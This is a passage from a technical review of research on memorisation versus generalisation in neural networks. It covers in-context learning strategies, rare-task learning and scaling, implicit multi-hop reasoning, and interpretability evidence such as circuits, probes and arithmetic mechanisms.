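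### A trade between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for how much a network relies on each method. They compared a "memorising" predictor, based only on the training tasks, with a "generalising" one, based on the whole distribution they came from. In regression, these are the stored-list method and ridge regression. They also used classification and predicting the colour of the next ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours.

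In their model, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorising predictor has weight 1/(1 + e<sup>−η</sup>), and the generalising predictor has the rest, where

η = γ N<sup>1−α</sup> ΔL − ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each as the size of the smallest file they got by compressing the code and data that the predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

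The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it includes every training task. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor counts for more, and the network may lose its ability to solve new tasks. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in fit, and both effects delay the switch. The switch comes at η = 0, or

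N* = [ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>) / (γ ΔL)]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

In the urn task, the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts. The fit to the networks' predictions was close in all three settings, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, even though each set of 11 training runs needed only three fitted constants.

Network size acts through β, the penalty on complexity. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, the networks memorised over a larger range of conditions and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. With invented values of 10,000 for K<sub>M</sub> and 1,000 for K<sub>G</sub>, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the difference K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup> from about 68 to about 24, so a wider network would switch to memorising much earlier.

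This agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger networks, but the formula doesn't explain why width lowers the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the values of β by fitting them to the trained networks, and they acknowledge that compressed file size is only a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. The formula also applies only when two predictors account for nearly all of a network's behaviour, and they tested it only on the training tasks.

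The two groups disagree about the effect of highly varied training data. Raventós and colleagues found that, with enough tasks, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. According to the formula, any advantage in fit eventually outweighs the complexity penalty, so the network should drift towards memorising, even if slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this slow drift in the urn task, even with many tasks. But if the advantage in fit is tiny, the switch may take longer than any practical training run, and the threshold would look permanent.

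### Copying by position or by content

Varied data can also change what a network learns when its size stays the same. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task where a trigger word appears twice and the network has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. In the training sequences, the number of filler words before the first trigger always equaled the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler words in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5.

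A network can therefore learn to copy the word at position 5 whenever the trigger is at position 9. This positional shortcut fails if the gaps are unequal. The general solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word after it.

Each gap length needs its own positional association, while an induction head works for all of them. If q<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training sequences with gaps of length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues measure variety by

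R = max<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

which compares the strongest positional association with the strength of the induction head. If every gap has length 3, R is 1. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, it is about 0.27. Six longer gaps, from 20 to 25, lower it further to about 0.19, because no single length dominates the sum.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues prove that the network learns the general solution when R is below a threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when R is above a slightly different threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of trigger words, because the signal for the induction head is divided among the triggers while the positional signal is the same for all of them.

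The proof covers only one large gradient step for each of two sets of weights. The network's input also includes the preceding word, which an ordinary transformer would need an extra layer to work out. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. It again did better on unequal gaps when the training gaps were more varied, but the transition was less sharp.

### When more examples slow learning

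More distinct examples do not always make a rule faster to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. Each sequence had five letters, and the network had to get all 36 entries right. Across training sets of 200 to 100,000 examples, it reached 98% accuracy on new sequences in the fewest training steps at an intermediate size. Larger training sets produced no comparable slowdown for multiplication of three-digit numbers.

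The slowdown appeared in networks with three to six layers and in one with eight, although the best dataset size varied. The deeper networks were also wider, so the experiment does not separate the effects of depth and width. The slowdown is measured in training steps, not final accuracy. Each step uses the same number of examples, so a network makes fewer passes through a larger dataset in the same number of steps. Networks learned in fewer passes when the dataset was larger.

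To look for a cause, So and colleagues used a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the new cell in perfectly random data, but chance imbalances in a small sample make it slightly informative. A network can use these imbalances, which are smaller in larger samples, to improve its guesses before it learns to combine both neighbours.

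To test this, So and colleagues trained the network on rows with 13 to 15 ones, where a single neighbour is informative. With larger datasets, the network learned the rule in far fewer steps than from evenly random rows, although the test rows were still evenly random. In another experiment, they removed the chance imbalances from the first step of a dataset of 2,000 examples, and the network took longer on average to fit it. Both changes also altered other properties of the data. The explanation is less certain for the DNA task, where So and colleagues did not measure such imbalances.

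An uneven training set therefore helped with Rule 90 but led to a shortcut in Li and Webb's experiment with fixed word roles. A likely reason is that the word roles were enough to answer every training prompt, so the network had no errors to correct by comparing words. In Rule 90, using one neighbour improves the guesses but still leaves many errors, and the network can avoid them on new rows only by learning to use both.

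## Rare tasks and chained facts

In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, each network had only one kind of problem to solve, and a larger network sometimes needed more varied training before it learned the general method. When a network has to learn many tasks at once, extra size can allow it to learn the rarest of them. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using a mathematical model and language models. In experiments on networks that combine stored facts, however, a network that was already large enough for a given set of facts gained nothing from more parameters.

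### What a scaling law implies about small networks

The loss of a language model falls predictably as the model and its training data grow. Researchers summarise this in a formula,

L(N, D) = L<sub>0</sub> + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and L<sub>0</sub> the loss that no model can avoid. The other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but A/N<sup>α</sup> remains, so a small model's loss levels off above L<sub>0</sub> however long it trains.

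Huang and colleagues quote values of about 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β. Suppose a large model divides its computing budget optimally between parameters and data. With these exponents, the formula implies that a model with about a quarter as many parameters would need unlimited data to match it, and that an even smaller one never could. This extrapolates a fitted curve, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may not hold with unlimited data. It also doesn't show what the smaller model fails to learn.

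### Learning the most useful features first

Huang and colleagues trained simple linear networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. Each task depends on several features of the input, some strong and some weak, and no two tasks share a feature. The network compresses the input into N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output layer for each task calculates the answer from them. Since the task is always specified, the tasks compete only for space in those N numbers.

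If task k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of the examples, and its j-th feature has strength λ<sub>k,j</sub>, learning that feature lowers the total loss by

u<sub>k,j</sub> = π<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k,j</sub>

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The table shows an invented case with two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%.

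| Feature | Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 uses all its space for the common task. Replacing that task's fourth feature with the rare task's main feature would raise the total loss by about 0.009. At width 5, the rare task's main feature also fits. A network of width 1 could have learned that feature if it had been trained on the rare task alone.

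A complex task's signal is spread over many features, so learning it well takes more width. In one experiment, the number of features needed to capture 90% of a task ranged from 2 to 12. Utility still predicted the results, but frequency alone did not, because a feature of the rarest and most complex task sometimes came before weaker features of more common tasks.

Errors on the individual tasks closely matched the theory after 100,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues then trained networks of six widths for a million steps. On the tasks the narrow networks had not learned, the error stayed close to that of always guessing the average, so these networks were not just slow to learn. They stress that the obstacle is learning from the mixture, since a narrow network can learn any of these tasks separately. But a linear network of width N can hold only N features, so no setting of a narrow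 network's weights would solve the whole mixture.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

Even a wide network has to learn a rare task from very few examples, in one setting only 0.25% of the total. Between those examples come many updates for other tasks, which can undo what the network has just learned. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that has settled on the common task's feature. An example of the rare task turns it by a small angle θ<sub>0</sub> towards the rare task's feature, and each later example of the common task turns it part of the way back. After G such examples, the remaining angle is

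θ<sub>G</sub> ≈ e<sup>−2ηG</sup> θ<sub>0</sub>

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the angle is left after 10 examples but only 14% after 100.

A wider network forgets less because it can learn the common tasks almost completely, so its errors on them become small and produce only small updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(λ<sub>1</sub>δ), where δ is the part of their signal that the network hasn't yet captured, weighted by frequency, and λ<sub>1</sub> is the highest utility among their features. In a wide enough network, δ can approach zero, which leaves the remaining units free for rare tasks.

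To test this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With the longest gap, narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks retained enough to keep improving. Longer gaps harmed networks of every width, but narrow ones much more. Some of that harm could come from the rare task getting fewer separate updates when gaps are longer, so the fact that narrow networks lost what they had learned between batches is more direct evidence of forgetting.

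In this account, keeping traces of individual examples helps a network learn a rule, because the traces accumulate until the network can generalise from them. This counts against the argument that a network too small to store answers must find the rule. In Huang and colleagues' mixture, the small networks lost the rare examples and did not learn a rule from them.

### Rare tasks in language models

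Huang and colleagues tested the theory on OLMo, a family of open language models, at five sizes from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. For each task, they took 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to decide whether the first of two tokens had the lower value. In the other, it had to add the values modulo 100. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing.

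The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per step to one every ten steps. Each training pair appears about ten times in a full run at one example per step, and about once at one every ten steps.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and did better on the test pairs. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when it was fairly common. At about 10 to 100 examples per step, the loss on the inserted task fell along with the loss on ordinary text, and the relationship between the two was much the same at every size, so extra size only made learning faster. With one example per step, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off while the larger models' loss kept falling. Larger models also reached a lower loss on the rare task for the same compute.

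Spacing mattered here too. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of comparison examples the same but grouped them into batches up to 100 steps apart. Long gaps between batches raised the loss, while short gaps made almost no difference.

They also compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would most improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied much more, by about 0.09. This is weaker evidence of interference than it seems, because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, and a positive similarity means that ordinary text was on average pushing these neurons in a helpful direction. Only the large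 variation suggests that text also disrupted what the small model had learned. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a small model would learn the task without the interference.

The comparison between sizes is imperfect because the smallest model had eight layers and the others 16, and all five had the same initial learning rate. Huang and colleagues also did not test models trained for much longer than usual, so the levelling off in small language models could be temporary, unlike in the linear networks. They suggest that showing a model more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than making the model larger.

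### Inferring facts from a knowledge graph

A language model may also need to combine facts it learned separately. If it has learned that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, it could work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. When a model does this without writing out the steps, researchers call it implicit reasoning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial facts. It learned to combine two of them by grokking, and it learned sooner with more training questions.

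In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that infers missing facts as well as any larger one. They trained models on knowledge graphs, in which each node is an entity, such as a person or place, and each edge is a fact that links two entities by a named relation.

To build a graph, they first generated random rules of two to four steps, such as "if X neighbours Y and Y is located in Z, then X is located in Z". They then added entities one at a time, favouring links to entities that already had many connections. This produces a few hubs and many sparsely connected entities, as in real knowledge graphs. At regular intervals they added facts that followed from the rules. The largest graphs had 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 100,000 training facts. They replaced all names with random numbers so that the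 models could not use the names' meanings.

The models had between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained only on single facts, without any statement of the rules. In the test, they had to choose the right entity from ten options for each of 1,000 missing facts that followed from the training facts. The nine wrong options were random, so a model could rule out some of them because they never occur with the relation in question. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model followed a chain of facts.

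In most experiments, Wang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the largest graphs. Longer training at first reduced the model size needed for the best result, but eventually that size stopped changing. They call this final size the optimal model size. It was larger for graphs with more facts, entities or relations, but the number of rules had little effect.

### Graph search entropy

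Wang and colleagues propose a single measure of a graph's complexity that predicts the optimal size. Imagine someone exploring the graph by following edges at random. The more ways there are to continue from each entity, the harder the walk is to predict. Graph search entropy adds up this uncertainty over the whole graph:

H(G) = N<sub>e</sub> (log<sub>2</sub> λ + H<sup>r</sup>)

N<sub>e</sub> is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. The logarithm of λ is the maximum average uncertainty per step about the next entity, over all random walks on the graph. H<sup>r</sup> is the average uncertainty about the next relation on the walk that reaches this maximum.

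In a simple graph of 10,000 entities, each entity might have four outgoing and four incoming edges, with a different relation on each outgoing edge. Then λ is 4, which gives 2 bits for the next entity, and four equally likely relations give another 2. The graph search entropy is 10,000 × 4, or 40,000 bits. In this graph the next entity already determines the relation, so the formula counts the same choice twice. The entropy is better understood as an index of complexity than as the number of bits a model has to store.

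Across the synthetic graphs, the optimal size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of graph search entropy, and a straight line explained 85% of the variation. That is about 0.008 bits per parameter, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most a model can reliably reason over. The line also came close to the optimal size for FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. The estimate is approximate because the team could try only certain model sizes and stopped training at 10,000 steps.

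They also prove, under several assumptions, that the optimal size should grow in proportion to the entropy. One assumption is that random names prevent the model from sharing information between similar entities. With meaningful names, a smaller model might be enough. The figure of 124 comes from the experiments, not the proof.

The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter is 1/250 of the 2 bits of stored facts per parameter found by Allen-Zhu and Li, but this ratio does not show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as storage. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the greater difficulty of reasoning, but they also point out that information is measured differently in the two figures. In the simple graph above, listing the target of each of the 40,000 edges takes about 530,000 bits, or about 270,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The fitted slope gives about 5 million parameters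 for the same graph, which is about 19 times as many. Most of the difference between 19 and 250 comes from the way the bits are counted.

### What happens above the optimal size

An earlier version of the paper was titled as a question about whether larger language models generalise better, and it reported that too many parameters could harm reasoning through excessive memorisation. The claim was based on a U-shaped curve. After long training, the loss on unseen facts fell and then rose as models grew, even though the training loss kept falling.

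In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues instead compare each model at the point in training where its loss on unseen facts is lowest. Larger models can then match the best result but do not improve on it. The original claim now holds only in part. Models above the optimal size may overfit if trained for too long, but stopping earlier can avoid this.

Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, the penalty that Varma and colleagues credit with removing memorised answers. Adding it might weaken the U-shaped curve.

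### How much data longer chains need

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, held the model fixed and varied the number of training questions. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from random weights on invented facts about people, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This question takes two hops, one to Jennifer's instructor and another to that person's teacher. The training data included every individual fact, and the test questions combined these facts in new ways.

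The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations. Questions always started from one of the same 100 people, so there were 100 × 20<sup>k</sup> possible questions with k hops. For each number of hops, the table shows the smallest training set, among those they tried, on which the model succeeded.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
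|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not reported |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100% | 6.3% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The increase is very large, but the dataset covers only three hop counts, and the two-hop figure may be higher than the minimum needed. As the number of hops rose, the required share of all possible questions fell from at most a half to an eighth, so the model was generalising to more and more combinations it had never seen.

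They then looked for the cause by limiting the relations available for the first two hops of four-hop questions. With one relation for each of these hops, 20,000 training questions were enough again. Yao and colleagues infer that the task is hard because of the number of possible combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. That is plausible, but fixed relations also let the model learn the first two hops as a single step from one person to another, which would turn a four-hop question into a three-hop one.

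When the model succeeded on four hops, it worked through the chain layer by layer. Yao and colleagues replaced the model's internal vector at the last position of a question with the vector from another question whose chain differed by one person. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second mainly affected the next two layers, and changing later people affected deeper layers.

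They also prove a minimum depth for such chains, on the assumption that attention doesn't depend on the person in the question:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p the numerical precision in bits, d the width and H the number of attention heads. For a model with GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, so it can't explain why the trained model spread four hops over several layers.

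Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped much less. With staged training, the parts of the model that handle early hops formed first, and later stages built on them. Using a larger model did not reduce the need for data as much, and Yao and colleagues report that the need remained heavy in GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters.

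### What each experiment held fixed

The studies seem to disagree about the value of size, but they asked different questions of it.

| Study | Training data | What varied | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, linear networks | New examples at every step, from a fixed mixture of tasks | Width and task frequency | Learned rarer and more complex tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | One graph at a time, about 100 passes through the largest | Model size, training time and the graph | No better result above the optimal size |
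| Yao and colleagues | A fixed set of facts, with questions combining them | Number of hops and of training questions | Still needed large amounts of data |

Huang and colleagues' linear networks also have a limit. In one experiment, each of the 32 tasks had a single feature, so a width of 32 was enough and a wider network had nothing left to learn. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit for a knowledge graph, an optimal model size that rose when they added facts, entities or relations. Ordinary text contains far more than 32 tasks, many of them very rare, so a limit found on one small graph is no evidence that language models have reached theirs.

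Training the linear networks for ten times as long did not help them fit the remaining tasks, and they had nothing to memorise because the examples were always new. In the knowledge graphs, longer training let smaller models catch up at first, but it also gave larger models more chances to memorise the same facts.

Neither large models nor long training can make up for combinations of facts missing from the training data. Four-hop questions can be rare in Huang and colleagues' sense, with too few examples among many others. But Yao and colleagues' models did not train on a comparable amount of unrelated text that could erase what they had learned, so their failures on small training sets are unlikely to come from the forgetting that Huang and colleagues describe. A model that has seen only a small share of the possible chains may fit them without learning to look up one fact after another.

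## What a mechanism found in one network shows about another

Yao and colleagues found that their GPT-2 model answered four-hop questions by working through the chain of people layer by layer. Other language models may not answer such questions this way, but many claims about algorithms inside networks depend on generalizing from one network to others.

Inferring that a circuit found in one network also operates in another requires three premises: the circuit explains the first network's behaviour, it is the only mechanism at work there, and it persists when researchers change the network's size, the training data or the seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights). Earlier results count against assuming the third. Li and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training examples could change how a model tracked reorderings, and Zhong and colleagues found that networks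 learned either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm depending on attention and width.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

High accuracy on new examples like those in training rules out pure memorisation but not a shortcut. On that evidence alone, BERT would have seemed to reason correctly about Zhang and colleagues' logic problems. An out-of-distribution test rules out only the solutions that fail it. If Saparov and colleagues had tested their network only on searches slightly longer than those in training, it would have seemed to use a general search method. Clock and Pizza both pass even a test of every possible pair of inputs, so accuracy alone can't show which of the two a network has learned.

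Researchers can also decode a quantity from a network's internal vectors, usually with a probe. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the probe may have done part of the computation itself. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for sums of two four-digit numbers. If the sum also has four digits, its first digit is either the total of the two first digits or one more, depending on the carry. A probe that learns to match each pair of first digits to an answer will therefore be right about half the time, even if the network hasn't done any addition.

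A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests for this in networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. The experimenters discarded everything in the feed-forward activations except their average and five waves, and the networks could still solve the problems. This is much better evidence that the networks use the waves than finding the waves in the activations would be.

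Splitting a network's weights into components shows what it could compute, but a component's size is a poor guide to its effect on the answers. One of Ye and colleagues' networks solved the two-chain graphs perfectly, although the weight remaining in its heuristic channel might have suggested that it relied on the degree shortcut. Conversely, in the looped network that Yang and colleagues studied, a bias that looked negligible after three loops ruined the answers after seven.

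Causal intervention is usually the strongest evidence, because the experimenter changes something inside the network and sees whether the answer changes. The result still depends on what replaces the original value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected feed-forward neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right option's score and the wrong option's score by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, so the selected neurons seemed to help the model recall capitals.

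But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed, which doesn't show where the model works out the answer. Li and Webb's flip rate avoids this problem because they replaced one rule's average activation with the other's rather than with zero.

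### Many circuits for one behaviour

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the usual criteria for a circuit are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Roughly, the circuit should reproduce the behaviour and include everything that matters and nothing else. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether such criteria single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check very many candidates.

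Their main example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers, but their intermediate results differ, so they are different algorithms.

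Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit in the network in isolation and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they looked for logical operations that matched the activations of its units. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for ways to place them in the network. An algorithm matches the network if changing one of its intermediate results always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change to the network's units. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

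As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. A larger network has many more parts to test, and two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as two. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so few inputs could distinguish one algorithm from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Still, two different algorithms passed a strict causal test, and that finding doesn't depend on how circuits are counted.

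Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. This may be enough for someone who wants to edit one model, but not for drawing conclusions about other networks, because two explanations that agree on a small network can make different predictions about a larger one. They also consider stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and to give causal reasons for anything it leaves out.

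Another reply is that the circuits may be different descriptions of the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits with an automatic method, using tokens from different frequency ranges and repeating each search three times.

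The circuits for different token frequency ranges differed, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for one range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches within the same range also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

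Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this. In the copying experiment, the tests could still have missed accuracy differences below about one to three percentage points, or differences within a single component.

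Different circuit diagrams are weak evidence that two networks work differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third judged both partly correct. The scoring method matters too, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only the selected ones, could raise its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

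Yavuz found a similar ambiguity in groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar, the correct answer, to Simba, an intermediate step. Yavuz tested 32 comparable cases in three smaller models. In each case, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 cases, but never did so when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

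Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to switch the answer, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it. Activations from an unrelated chain also reduced the margin considerably, so part of the effect was disruption rather than a transfer of the intermediate answer. The successful switch doesn't show that the model needs those 12 neurons or stores the intermediate step in them.

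### Correct sums beneath memorised answers

Two mechanisms can also work together on the same input, as Du and colleagues found when they trained transformers to add four-digit numbers. In the main experiment, 5% of the 40,000 training sums had random wrong answers in which every digit was wrong. A training example might give 7143 for 3012 + 2473, which is really 5485. By the end of training, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly. (Most of the results concern the first digit of the answer.)

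The network learned to add before it learned the wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about 5,000 steps, it began to give the wrong answers instead. This order is the reverse of grokking, and Du and colleagues don't claim that networks always learn this way.

They then looked for the correct digit inside the finished network with the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into scores for the possible tokens, a step the network normally performs only after its last layer. The method uses no trained probe, which could do the addition itself. Just before the last layer, the lens gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

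So the network had computed at least part of the correct answer before overwriting it. It would also score about half by adding the two first digits without the carry, so it may not have finished the sum at that point. But when Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the rest of the sum almost perfectly, which suggests that it could still add those numbers.

Du and colleagues used a second task to test whether memorised answers depend on the correct computation. A network has to identify Adam's mentor to work out the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", but it could recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. Removing the information about the mentor from the network's vectors made it less likely to give memorised wrong answers, though this harmed correct reasoning on new questions more. The memorised answers therefore depended partly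 on the reasoning.

In the addition network, the memorised answers came from small changes to neurons that already helped with addition. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. After the network memorised this wrong answer, the neuron's activation for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern of activation stayed much the same. Replacing the activations in the later feed-forward layers with those from before memorisation removed much of the support for the wrong answers and did little harm to performance on new sums.

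A researcher who studied only correctly labelled sums would find a mechanism for addition and conclude that the network adds. That conclusion is true of nearly all inputs, but it would be wrong about the network's output on 2,000 training examples. Someone who decoded the correct digit just before the last layer might also wrongly expect the network to output it.

Network size affected whether both mechanisms developed. A network with four layers and a width of 256 memorised all the wrong sums, while one with eight layers and a width of 128 did not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider networks memorise better. However, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, so the wider network's four layers had about twice as many parameters in total as the narrower network's eight.

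Storage capacity is unlikely to explain the difference. The largest set of wrong sums in these experiments had 4,000 answers, which take at most about 52,000 bits to store. A transformer with eight layers and a width of 128 normally has about 1.6 million parameters in its layers, enough to store over a million bits even at the low rate that Song and Ye measured. The narrower network may have needed more than the 12,000 training steps it got.

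Du and colleagues also found the two-stage pattern in a much larger network. They reset Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to random weights and trained it on the same sums. It again computed correct digits in earlier layers and overwrote them in later ones. This is good evidence that the pattern persists across network sizes, though only for one task and one way of corrupting the answers.

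### Addition in pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also learn some arithmetic. Two papers on nearly the same models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the models use a large collection of rules of thumb, while *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that they use the Clock algorithm.

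Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of its performance on each arithmetic operation. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds to 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one of the numbers in the problem, such as being even. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only a little, but together they can make it the highest.

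Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type should cover fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, in models of different sizes. In Pythia, the same kind of test worked at every stage of training they examined, so these neurons don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

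Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on several circles and a line at once, a shape they call a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a table of fitted weights, and each period T contributes one cosine and one sine. In 47 + 85, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, because 7 + 5 is 2 on a ten-hour clock. The circle with period 100 gives 32, and the line distinguishes 32 from 132.

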